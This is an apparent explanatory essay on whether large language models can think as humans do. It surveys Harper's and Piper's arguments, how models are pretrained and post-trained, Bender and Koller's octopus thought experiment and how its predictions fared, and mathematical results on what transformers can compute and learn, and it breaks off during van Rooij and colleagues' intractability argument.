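# Are AI Systems Fundamentally Incapable of Human-Like Thinking, or Can Training on Convincing Text Produce It?

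## What the two arguments claim and how language models are trained

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and assigns probabilities to what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built around such models. Developers first adjust the network's numbers until it predicts an enormous body of human writing well, then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. The finished systems write essays, computer programs and mathematical proofs. Philosophers, linguists, AI researchers and journalists disagree about whether any of this amounts to human-like thinking. They disagree partly about facts, such as what training produces inside a model, and partly about what the word "thinking" means.

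### Harper's claim and Piper's reply

Tyler Austin Harper argued in The Atlantic in June 2025 that language models "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all". The essay, *What Happens When People Don't Understand How AI Works*, said that they write by making "statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another". It drew on two critical books, Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* and *The AI Con* by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna. Bender had also co-written the 2021 paper that introduced the label "stochastic parrots" for language models. Harper worried mainly about a practical risk, that people who take fluent text for a sign of a mind may come to treat a chatbot as a therapist, a friend or a spiritual guide.

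Harper's claim that AI is a con is about what kind of thing a language model is, not whether the technology is useful. Briefly's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not Intelligent* quotes Harper's statement in the essay that calling AI a con "isn't to say that the technology is not remarkable", or that it will not transform the world. A list of impressive feats therefore does not directly refute Harper.

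The essay's best-known sentences give a mechanism and a conclusion, with little in between. With the missing steps filled in from what critics of this kind usually hold, the argument for incapacity runs:

1. Language models get their abilities from training to produce text that is likely to follow other text.
2. Such training yields mastery of patterns among words and nothing more. In particular, it yields no connection between the words and the things they are about.
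3. Thinking and understanding, as people do them, require more than mastery of patterns among words.
4. Nothing that developers add (more data, larger networks, better prompts, further training) closes the gap.

Conclusion: language models cannot think as people do, however convincing their text becomes.

The journalist Kelsey Piper replied to Harper in early 2026 with *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, published in The Argument. She calls Harper's account "highbrow misinformation", Joseph Heath's term for claims that are rarely false word for word but mislead well-read people. Her first argument is that predicting text is only the first stage in making a product like ChatGPT. Her second argument is based on how AI behaves. While she worked on the article, Claude was rewriting parts of a video game for her in another window. When the game crashed, Claude found the screenshot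 of the error message on her desktop, read it and fixed the fault. Piper grants that Claude is not the same kind of entity as a person, but finds it obtuse to deny that it is smart in any recognizably human sense.

Others on Piper's side add two claims that her article does not develop, about what good prediction requires and about how hard it is to prove that an ability is absent. Put together, and numbered on from the first list, the argument for capacity runs:

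5. Human writing records human knowledge and reasoning, so a system that predicts writing on every subject well enough needs much of that knowledge and reasoning itself.
6. Training favors whatever internal workings predict best, and later training directs them toward following instructions and getting answers right.
7. The finished systems carry out tasks that count as evidence of thinking when people do them, and they should count as evidence here too.
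8. Nobody has shown that human thinking requires some ability which systems of this kind must lack.

Conclusion: training that begins with convincing text can produce human-like thinking, and the claim of fundamental incapacity is at best unproven.

That conclusion makes a bold claim and a cautious one. The cautious claim depends only on premise 8, and a reader could accept it while doubting that any current model thinks. The direct conflict is between premises 2 and 5, which give opposite accounts of what a system must contain to predict text well. Piper's article mostly disputes premises 1 and 4.

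### Three meanings of "fundamentally incapable"

People who say that a language model "cannot" think may be making different claims, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

The claim may be that the network can't carry out the operation in question, whatever its adjustable numbers are set to. Mathematicians can sometimes prove or disprove a claim like this, but the proof applies only to the machine it describes. A proof about a network that can't write out intermediate steps or call a calculator doesn't cover one that can.

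The claim may instead be about training, in which case some setting of the network's numbers might produce human-like thinking, but learning from text will never lead to it. Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, comes close to this view in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* (2026). Collins grants that computers make discoveries in closed spaces, where someone has supplied clean data or fixed rules, and that people could not have made some of these discoveries. But he argues that genuine scientific discovery requires involvement in a community that can invent new language for problems nobody foresaw. His argument doesn't concern the network's computing power, and it wouldn't apply to a machine that really did take part in such a community.

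The last possibility is that the claim is conceptual, and nothing a language model does would count as thinking because thinking requires, for example, a living body or conscious experience. Test results have no bearing on this kind of claim. The cognitive neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield objects that denying all thought to language models takes "a new and rather convoluted definition" of the word (quoted in Reason's *A Cognitive Neuroscientist's Take on How AI Models Think*, 2026). Piper argues that critics who mean "conscious" by "intelligent" should say so and stop talking about token prediction. In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand* (2026), Masley defends the position in his title but declines to argue that models have phenomenal consciousness, the felt experience of being someone. A critic who holds that thought requires felt experience could agree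 with Masley about every observable fact and still reject his conclusion.

Harper's "do not, cannot, and will not" is compatible with all three. The talk of statistical guessing suggests a limit on training, while the phrase "recognizably human sense" suggests a point about concepts. The ambiguity also matters outside magazines. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) examined scientific publishers' AI policies and found that SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science both describe these systems as "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". Lin objects that this wording treats such thinking as all or nothing, when an editor needs to know which tasks a given system does reliably. Lin partly agrees with each side, crediting models with functional understanding, the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, but denying them the embodied,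 experiential understanding that people have.

### Pretraining

Premises 1, 2, 5 and 6 depend on what training consists of. The first stage, pretraining, begins by cutting text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a vocabulary of possible tokens, fixed in advance. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 50,257, according to *Words as Difference Makers* (Pietsch 2026), and OpenAI's more recent pair of models, *gpt oss*, has 201,088, according to its documentation. Given a sequence of tokens, the network returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding program picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again, repeating this thousands of times for a long answer. Pietsch notes that the text is most human-like when the program sometimes picks a less probable token.

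In training, the computer hides the next token of a real text and compares the network's probabilities with the token that the writer in fact used. The penalty, or loss, is usually the cross-entropy:

L = −Σ p(i) log q(i)

Here q(i) is the probability that the network gave to token i, and p(i) is 1 for the token that really came next and 0 for all the others. Every term but one is therefore zero, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right token. Using natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.69 if that probability was one half, about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred, and zero if it was 1. The computer then uses a method called gradient descent, which works out which direction of change in each adjustable number would lower the loss and moves every number a small step that way. Developers repeat this step over trillions of tokens. GPT-3, the 2020 successor to GPT-2,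 had 175 billion adjustable numbers.

No one has to label the data or program in the rules of grammar or arithmetic. Anything resembling such rules in a trained network is there because it lowered the loss. Both sides accept this description but disagree about how much training to lower the loss can produce.

Pietsch describes the finding that loss falls according to power laws in the size of the network, the amount of data and the computing power used. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released the company's figures for average loss on code that its models had not seen in training. *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), in The Vanguard USA, reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began to resolve open mathematics problems OpenAI had been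 posing to its models. If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability given to the right token rose from about 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to about 47 percent for the model at 0.76. That gain looks small compared with the change in what the systems do, but later training also improved over the same years, so better prediction does not explain all of the change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates from the same data that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

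A network with only this training is called a base model, and it behaves differently from a chatbot. Piper gave the GPT-2 base model the words "who was the president in 1880". A chatbot would answer Rutherford B. Hayes, but GPT-2 continued the sentence with "and the first president ever to resign under fire in his final year", then described an election to Congress in 1887. When Piper added a request to answer in iambic pentameter, the model produced an invented history of a Mrs. Taylor and her letters. In ordinary prose, a fragment like Piper's usually leads into more about the person, so GPT-2 produced that, with made-up facts in the vocabulary of a history textbook.

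The example shows how a base model responds to a question, but it is weaker evidence of what base models can do. GPT-2 is small and old, as Piper admits, and a 2026 chatbot differs from it in size and data as well as in later training. A stronger base model will often answer correctly if the prompt makes an answer the natural continuation, for instance by listing questions with an answer after each.

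### Post-training

Developers turn a base model into an assistant by post-training. One part is instruction tuning, which trains the model on examples of requests followed by good responses. Another is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's responses and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Lin stresses that both procedures change the same numbers that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so the common view of post-training as a politeness filter added to an unchanged model is wrong.

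Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program that must pass its tests. In Mounk and Bau's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, Bau, who studies the internal workings of neural networks, explains in simple terms that training strengthens the network's connections when it gets an answer right and weakens them when it gets one wrong, billions of times over. The difference from pretraining matters for premise 1, because pretraining scores the network against the token a writer actually used, while reinforcement learning on a checkable task needs no example text. The network produces a whole attempt, the checker scores it, and the steps that led to a high score become more probable, whether or not anyone has written anything like them.

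"Trained only on convincing text" describes base models, not the assistants that Harper was writing about, and it fits current assistants even less. Human approval does reward being convincing, since a rater can prefer an answer that merely sounds right, but a test that a program either passes or fails does not.

Reinforcement on checkable tasks has also made the chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer, much more useful. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for its next run, so it can use earlier results in later steps. The Vanguard USA reports Pachocki's caveat that chain-of-thought reasoning raises a model's capabilities without lowering its loss, so the loss figures don't fully measure what a finished system can do.

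Tools make the product differ even more from the model. Lin cites GeneGPT, a system that let an existing language model query genetics databases without changing the model itself. GeneGPT scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

### Whether the finished system is still a next-token predictor

A reader commenting on Piper's article argued that all language models at every stage are next-token predictors, that post-training shifts the probabilities, and that almost all the information comes from the base model. The reader is right about the mechanism, and Lin agrees that each run of a finished model is still next-token prediction. Piper's flat statement that today's assistants are not simply next-token predictors goes too far if it is about the form of the output, but it is right about what the probabilities represent. After reinforcement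 learning, the probabilities are tuned to produce answers that score well rather than to estimate what a writer would have put next, so calling them predictions is misleading.

One of Piper's supporting arguments does not work. Piper points out that an assistant will produce surprising, hard-to-predict text on request, and asks how a machine for producing likely text could do that. It can because surprising text is the likely continuation of a request for surprising text.

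Piper and Pachocki also disagree about which stage of training contributes more to a model's intelligence. Piper credits post-training with almost all the intelligent behavior people see. Pachocki holds nearly the reverse, that the later methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. OpenAI's figures partly support both views. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He infers that the company's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. From GPT-5.3 on, pretraining improved quickly again. Most likely, post-training can achieve a great deal with a good base model but not much with a poor one. For example, GPT-2 probably could not have repaired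 a video game after any amount of post-training.

If so, a defender of Harper can replace premise 1 with the more careful claim that the abilities come mainly from predicting text, and that later training selects and sharpens them. Piper's account of training does not challenge that version, but Scott Alexander's reply does, because *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) separates the task that shaped a system from the workings that the task produced. The argument for incapacity then depends mostly on premise 2, that learning to predict text yields only patterns among words.

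## The case that text alone cannot teach understanding

The best-known defence of premise 2 is *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), a 2020 paper by the computational linguists Emily Bender of the University of Washington and Alexander Koller of Saarland University. Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on the form of language "has a priori no way to learn meaning". They think this follows from what the training data consists of, so nobody needs to test a model to reach the conclusion, and no amount of extra text could overturn it. Researchers had been arguing about the claim on Twitter since 2018, as *To Dissect an Octopus* recounts, and the paper won a prize at the 2020 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

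### Form, meaning and intent

By form, Bender and Koller mean anything observable about language: marks on a page, bytes in a file, movements of the mouth or hands. By meaning they mean a relation between forms and something outside language, which they write as a set of pairs:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions in a language, and I is the set of communicative intents, the things speakers want to convey or get done. Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it. When someone says "Open the window!", the intent concerns an actual window in the room they share with the listener. Intents can also concern bank accounts or imaginary worlds, so the definition doesn't require every word to refer to a physical object.

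Conventional meaning lies between expression and intent, and stays the same whenever people use the expression. Bender and Koller write this as another relation, C ⊆ E × S, where S is the set of conventional meanings. These meanings must also connect to something outside language, because a sentence must have conditions under which it would be true. A listener combines conventional meaning with knowledge of the situation to work out what the speaker intends. If a photographer asks you to "do a Napoleon", you can tell from the language that the request refers to the French emperor, but you have to infer that you should put a hand inside your coat.

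Bender and Koller argue from these definitions that a language model, which they define as a system trained only to predict strings, learns neither M nor C. Both relations link expressions to things that are not expressions, but the model's training data contains only expressions. One side of a relation does not carry enough information to learn the relation. More text doesn't help, because it adds only more expressions.

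The argument's weak point is its claim about one side of a relation, which is not a truth of logic. An archaeologist who finds only tax receipts can learn a good deal about harvests, because the harvests helped determine what the clerks wrote. Bender and Koller describe text as a projection of people's intents into linguistic form, and a projection loses some information and keeps some. How much it keeps depends on the text and the world, and it's hard to see how anyone could settle that by reasoning alone.

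### The octopus

Bender and Koller make their case mainly through a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O can't see the islands and starts with no English, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day O cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

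Small talk goes well, since it mostly has to be friendly and coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building it, and asks how B's attempt turned out. O has never encountered a rope or a coconut and can't build anything from the message, so O replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B often wrote in similar conversations. A may well be satisfied, but only because A supplies the meaning. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has a couple of sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon, but O can't offer anything useful.

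Bender and Koller conclude from the story that O did not learn what the words mean, because O's evidence contained only their form. They are not arguing that O is stupid or unconscious, or that no machine could ever understand. They also predict that O's use of language will sooner or later diverge from that of someone who connects words with the world. This prediction separates them from the philosopher John Searle, whose Chinese Room of 1980 contains a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Searle assumes that the answers are flawless and still denies that there is understanding. Bender and Koller say that a system trained only on form would fail a sensitive enough test. Their view is therefore easier to test against evidence than his, which is to their credit.

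The bear example is a poor test of the inference, though. Bender and Koller concede that answering A takes reasoning and creativity as well as a link between words and things. More importantly, A needs only words in reply. To give useful advice, O has to know that a sharp stick is better than a blunt one and that running from a bear is a bad idea, and people have written both of these down. O doesn't have to recognize a stick. It can't pick the coconut out of a row of objects, but A never asks it to.

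O also had very little to learn from. Two islanders' small talk contains no survival manuals, while a language model's training text contains many. Bender and Koller reply that quantity is irrelevant, because people keep having new things to say and O would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and responses. But a learner without understanding in their sense could instead find a rule that covers cases it has never seen.

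Their evidence from children has a similar gap. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German, and English-learning infants learned Mandarin sound distinctions from a live speaker but not from recordings. Toddlers learn a word when an adult names what both are looking at, but not when the voice comes from behind a screen. These findings are good evidence about how children learn, but weaker evidence about a system that learns only from text and reads more of it than a person could in thousands of lifetimes.

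### What became of the predictions

Bender and Koller made several testable predictions, the plainest of which concerns arithmetic. They gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and published five continuations. Four contained wrong answers (seven, six, ten and five), and one turned into dialogue. They judged the problem to be "beyond the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM", because it requires interpreting the words as arithmetic.

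That prediction had failed before the conference opened in July 2020. GPT-3 was a pure language model in the paper's sense, and OpenAI had published its results in late May in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, by Brown and colleagues. With some worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got all the two-digit additions right and about 80 percent of the three-digit ones. With no examples, it got about 77 percent of the two-digit additions. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for the three-digit addition problems and found fewer than 1 percent of them, so memorization can't explain the scores.

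Bender and Koller could answer that writing the right numeral isn't the same as understanding numbers. But they chose the task because they thought it required interpretation. Either text can teach the interpretation the task requires, or the task never required any, and GPT-2's failure wasn't evidence that it lacked meaning.

They also put the bear problem to GPT-2. One continuation was to punch the bear and run to the store, and another was to place the sticks over your head until your heart stopped. A current assistant given the same problem will typically give sensible advice about the bear and explain how to sharpen the sticks or lash them together. Assistants have had post-training, so they are not pure language models and strictly fall outside the prediction. Still, readers who took the octopus example as a guide to what chatbots would be able to do were badly misled.

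The prediction about computer code is more careful. Bender and Koller say that a model trained on all the Java programs on GitHub, without ever seeing what any program does when it runs, could not work out a program's output. Real training data doesn't meet that condition, because it is full of tutorials and of unit tests, which are short checks that state what a piece of code should return. Bender and Koller considered this and replied that a learner could use unit tests only if its developers had equipped it to identify and interpret them. Later results count against that reply. In *CRUXEval*, Gu and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict the output of 800 short functions written in Python. Code Llama, a model trained to predict text and code, got 46 percent right, and GPT-4 with a chain of thought got 81 percent. Code Llama had no built-in component for interpreting unit tests, so if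 it needed them, prediction training was enough for it to learn to use them.

Bender and Koller imagine a system trained on a large amount of English text and many photos, with nothing to connect the two. It should be unable to count how many dogs in a picture are jumping when asked, since they hold that text alone contains no information about which things in the world the words refer to.

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) tested something close to this in *It's a (Blind) Match!* They measured how similar categories are to one another in a vision model, did the same for the category names in a language model, and searched for the pairing that best aligned the two sets of similarities. If cats are close to dogs and far from trucks in both models, that narrows down which word goes with which kind of picture. For many sets of categories, the method found correct pairings without any labelled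 photos. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), which reviews a wider set of findings, also concludes that separately learned representations share semantic structure, and uses this directly against the octopus argument. The matching worked best on selected sets of categories and is much simpler than counting jumping dogs, but it should not have worked at all if text contained no information about what words refer to.

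Bender and Koller admit that their conclusion would seem to be in trouble if systems trained on separate texts in two languages came to translate as well as systems trained on translated pairs. This hasn't had a clean test, because large collections of web text contain translations by accident. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, found more than 30 million translated pairs in the training data of Google's PaLM model. If systems trained without such pairs did succeed, Bender and Koller suggest, it might show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. A defender can say the same about any task, but then no performance could count against the claim, and the claim would no longer predict anything about performance.

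The behavioral half of the argument has held up poorly. The other half, that a text-only system lacks M by definition, still stands, but it is no longer a basis for predicting what such a system will fail to do.

### The stochastic parrot, and what its authors say now

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave the argument its famous label in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Most of the paper is about other problems, such as the energy that large models use and the prejudices in internet text. In one sentence, they define a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities of how the forms combine, "but without any reference to meaning". They add that its text is not grounded in communicative intent, any model of the world or any model of the reader's state of mind.

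This goes further than the octopus paper, in which Bender and Koller (2020) accepted that models learn grammatical structure, similarities between words, and "some reflection of meaning", and left it to researchers to find out how much. Denying that models have any model of the world is a bolder claim, and people can check it by looking inside a network. If the stitched pieces are long, GPT-3's ability to do sums already contradicts the stitching metaphor, and if they are as short as single tokens, the metaphor also describes anyone who writes with an alphabet. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) observes that people sometimes misread the metaphor as denying that models have any learned internal structure, but the original wording encourages that reading.

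In an interview for El País, *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), Bender maintains her main point that language models manipulate only form, and says people take the output for communication because they interpret language by reflex. In November, in El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), she adds that readers imagine a mind behind the text that does not exist. She blames the companies for encouraging this, for example by having chatbots write "I" and show the moving dots that mean someone is typing. She also mentions that companies hire people to write dialogues and possible answers, but only as another reason the output looks human. By the 2020 paper's own standards, this practice deserves more attention, because such examples pair a request with what the person making it wanted.

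The argument has also shifted away from what models fail to do. Bender and Inie (2026) write in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* that even the most flawless execution of a task we associate with intelligence would not make a system intelligent. This is consistent with the octopus paper, which left open whether passing a conversation test would prove intelligence. Unlike that 2020 argument, which included a forecast of failure, the newer one doesn't depend on models failing.

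Margaret Mitchell signed the 2021 paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". According to *Hunting undead stochastic parrots*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, Mitchell now says that the label "stochastic parrot" applies to language models and not to "AI systems", and defends it as a guard against treating machines as people. The post objects that the 2021 paper warns about human-like machines in a separate paragraph, so the phrase itself was a description of what models are. The post seems right about the paper's text, but Mitchell's distinction is still a concession, because the products that the public argues about are AI systems, which Mitchell excludes.

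### Meaning from relations among words

One reply is that Bender and Koller picked the wrong definition of meaning. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models*, argue that much of a concept's meaning lies in its conceptual role, the way it relates to other concepts in the same mind. Someone who knows that you buy a postage stamp, stick it on an envelope and can't use it twice knows most of what there is to know about stamps, and could have learned all of it by reading. Words like "justice" also have no object to point at.

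If Piantadosi and Hill are right, one can't tell from a system's training data whether it has meanings. One would have to examine how its internal states relate to one another, so Bender and Koller's claim could not hold a priori.

Bender and Koller anticipated this objection. They answer that a web of relations among expressions is still inside language, and that calling it meaning leaves out what language is for. They cite the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who pointed out that nobody could learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone, since every definition leads only to more Chinese. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem.

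Part of this disagreement is about the word "meaning." *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the logician Gottlob Frege's distinction between a term's reference, the thing it picks out, and its sense, the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but a person can know one name and be surprised to learn that the other refers to the same planet. The octopus argument has force if meaning is reference alone, but if meaning also includes sense, a model's representations can carry some of it.

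The remaining question is whether a web of relations can fix what the words are about. In principle, one pattern of relations might fit several different sets of things equally well. The matching of words with photos suggests that the actual web is irregular enough to narrow the options a lot, but a fit may not be enough. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that a resemblance between a model's internal structure and the world counts as representation only if the system exploits the resemblance in a way that explains its success at a task. For example, a stain shaped like Norway isn't a map until someone uses it to find Bergen. This condition is a difficulty for a text-only model because its tasks appear to be about text, but it is less of a difficulty for a model that repairs programs or directs a robot.

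### Reference borrowed from other speakers

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) accept that reference matters but argue that models' words may already refer to things. They start from externalism, the view in philosophy of language that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. The philosopher Hilary Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but when he said "elm" the word still referred to elms, because he belonged to a community whose use of the word traces back to those trees.

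The text in a training set has the same kind of history. "Elm" appears in it because people dealt with elms and wrote about them, so a model that learns the word from that text may also inherit its reference. This undermines a step in the octopus argument, where Bender and Koller infer from O's inability to pick out a coconut that O doesn't know what "coconut" refers to. Putnam couldn't pick out an elm either, yet nobody concludes that the word "elm" was meaningless when he used it.

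Mandelkern and Linzen's argument has limits. Putnam intended to use the word as other English speakers do, and a critic can deny that a model intends anything. Reference also requires little understanding on this view. If Putnam's "elm" refers to elms, so does the "elm" of a person who knows only that it's some kind of tree, and we would not say that person understands much about elms. Mandelkern and Linzen give a good answer to anyone who says that a model's words can't be about the world, but they leave open whether the model can do anything intelligent with those words.

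### Proofs about text without grounding

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg, Schwartz and Smith, 2021) treats the question mathematically. Its learner never sees what expressions stand for but can find out whether two expressions are equal in a given context. Programmers often write such equality checks, for example to test that a function returns 8. The learner's goal is to give two expressions the same internal representation exactly when they have the same meaning.

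The learner can succeed if every expression in the language keeps the same value wherever it appears. It goes through all possible expressions in a fixed order and encodes each expression as the first one equal to it, so "3 + 5" and "10 − 2" get the same code. Merrill and colleagues show that if an expression's value can change with its context, as a variable's does in a program, the task can become uncomputable, meaning that no procedure can succeed for every language of that kind. Natural languages have many such expressions, including "I" and "here".

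This result is the best formal support for Bender and Koller's claim, but it is narrower than the claim. It rules out perfect success across a whole class of languages. It does not rule out a system that gets one actual language mostly right, or one that learns from richer evidence than statements of equality. The positive half of the result also counts against the idea that form never contains enough signal to learn meaning.

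*Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) goes further in that direction. It considers entailment, where the truth of one sentence guarantees the truth of another. Cooperative speakers avoid saying what their listeners can already infer. After "I have two dogs", few people add "I have a dog". If speakers did this consistently, a perfect predictor of their text would give such redundant sentences a low probability, and one could work out from its probabilities which sentences entail which. The form of the text would therefore contain evidence of entailment, which is a large part of what linguists mean by conventional meaning.

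In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024), Merrill and colleagues tried a similar test on actual language models. The models' probabilities revealed entailment well above chance, but in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicted. One likely reason is that real writers, unlike the theory's idealized ones, often repeat themselves in order to explain. The models had picked up something about entailment, but the theory was wrong about how. Neither result shows that text connects any word with a thing, but both show that "only patterns among words" can include patterns that exist because of what the words mean.

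### Images, tools and feedback

Bender and Koller's argument applies to systems trained only on text. They wrote that if developers add grounding data, such as photos or records of whether a listener understood, a system could conceivably learn meaning to the extent that the data reflects what people intended. They also wrote that large language models may become important components of a full solution.

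Much of the development since then has added such data. A model trained on captioned photos gets the link between words and pictures that the octopus in the thought experiment lacked. Reinforcement learning on code scores a program by what it does when it runs, which is how Bender and Koller define a program's meaning. Human ratings partly indicate whether an answer gave people what they asked for. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use that feedback to adapt. A language model in that role, like the one that read an error message off Piper's screen and fixed the game, is no longer in the octopus's position.

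A critic could argue that a photo also reaches the network as numbers, so everything inside a computer is form. Bender and Koller don't make this argument, and it would apply to people too, since the eye sends the brain only electrical signals. A better objection is that the grounding is limited. Raters judge text on a screen, sometimes carelessly, and most of what a model contains about coconuts still comes from reading. That is a fair point about the degree of grounding, but it gives no reason to expect a permanent barrier.

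Some philosophers doubt that all this solves Harnad's problem. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that language models circumvent the problem, because they rely on content that people have already connected with the world. That may be true of a base model, but it is also true of most of what any person knows about ancient Rome. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) separates two requirements that critics often conflate, and accepts only grounding. Critics who also require a living body, or a speaker who can answer to others for what they say, need an argument beyond the octopus thought experiment.

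The paper supports Harper's premise 2 for a model trained only on text, although evidence since 2020 has weakened even that support. But it conflicts with premise 4, which holds that nothing developers add could close the gap, because Bender and Koller named several additions that might.

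## The case from mathematical limits on what models can compute or learn

A mathematical proof that AI systems are fundamentally incapable of human-like thinking would be stronger evidence than any thought experiment, because no later model could overturn it. Several published theorems might provide such a proof, but only if their assumptions fit the systems people use.

### What a transformer can do in one pass

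Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a fixed number of stages called layers. Each layer processes every position in the text at the same time, and each position can draw on information from earlier ones. A calculation that needs the result of another has to happen in a later layer. GPT-3 has 96 layers, whether the prompt is ten words long or a thousand.

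Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and then swaps pairs of cups many times. The obvious way to follow the ball takes one step per swap. A faster way is to combine neighboring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which handles a thousand swaps in about ten rounds. The number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, but a network's number of layers is fixed, so for any given network, some sequences should be too long. Other tasks have no known shortcut. If each line of a thousand-line computer program uses the result of the line before, the only known way to get the final value is generally to take about a thousand steps in a row, which is about ten times the number of layers in GPT-3.

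Theorists express this limit with a class of problems called TC⁰. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits whose gates can take majority votes can solve it at a fixed depth for any input length, with a size that grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. The class includes multiplication and sorting. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results put transformers that write no intermediate steps inside TC⁰. Following the cups lies outside TC⁰ if, as most theorists believe, TC⁰ is smaller than a neighboring class called NC¹. This was unproven when researchers worked out these results, so even the one-pass limit partly depends on a conjecture.

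### What chain of thought adds

The limit goes away once the model can write down intermediate results. If it writes the ball's position after every swap, each pass has to handle only one swap, which a shallow network can do. The model can work through the thousand-line program the same way, one line at a time.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much computing power the written steps add. A few steps add little. According to the summary of their result in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), if the number of steps can grow as a polynomial in the input length (its square or cube, say), transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. P covers most of what ordinary software does. With no limit on the number of steps, a transformer can imitate any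 Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory.

The proofs use the text the transformer writes as the Turing machine's memory. A Turing machine has an internal state and a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. At each step, the transformer writes a token that records the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move. It adds up all the earlier moves to find the head's current position, then looks back through its text for the symbol it last wrote there.

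These results assume that the network's arithmetic gets slightly more precise as inputs get longer, and that the network can write for as long as it needs, which real models can't. More importantly, the theorems guarantee only that a suitable setting of the network's numbers exists, and training might never find it. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that gradient descent does find one for some artificial tasks like cup-following, but nobody has a similar proof for human-like thinking.

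Still, if human thinking is a computation that takes polynomial time, the results show that some transformer with a long enough chain of thought can perform it. That rules out one version of the incapacity claim, that the network could not carry out the operations of thought with any choice of parameters. Any remaining mathematical barrier would have to concern whether training can find the right parameters.

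### The claim that learning human behavior is intractable

The most ambitious attempt is *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024). They accept that human cognition is a form of computation, so a machine could have it in principle. But they argue that producing such a machine by learning from data is intractable, meaning the resources required grow so fast with the complexity of the situations it must handle that no realistic amount is enough. The Dutch-language trade site Computable wrote that there will never be enough computing power to reach human-level cognition by machine learning, and quoted the lead author, cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij, calling it "impossible".

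The proof is about a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples of human behavior as time allows. The formal problem has these parts:

- Each example is a pair (s, b), where s is a situation and b is something a person did in it. Both are strings of zeros and ones, and n is the length of s.
- D is the probability distribution that the examples come from.
- B is the set of all possible behaviors, and B_s is the set of behaviors that people might show in situation s.
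- K is the largest program that fits in the engineer's computer.

The engineer must find a program of size K or less, for an algorithm A, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that A does something human-like in a random situation. The fraction on the right is the score that random guessing would get, and ε(n) is the margin above it. The margin can be tiny, but it must be at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed d once n is large. The engineer only has to succeed with some probability δ(n) that meets the same condition.

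Van Rooij and colleagues simplify the engineer's problem in other ways too. They assume that the data contain no errors, that the engineer can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented, and that a suitable algorithm exists. They reason that if the problem is intractable even under these assumptions, the real one must be harder.

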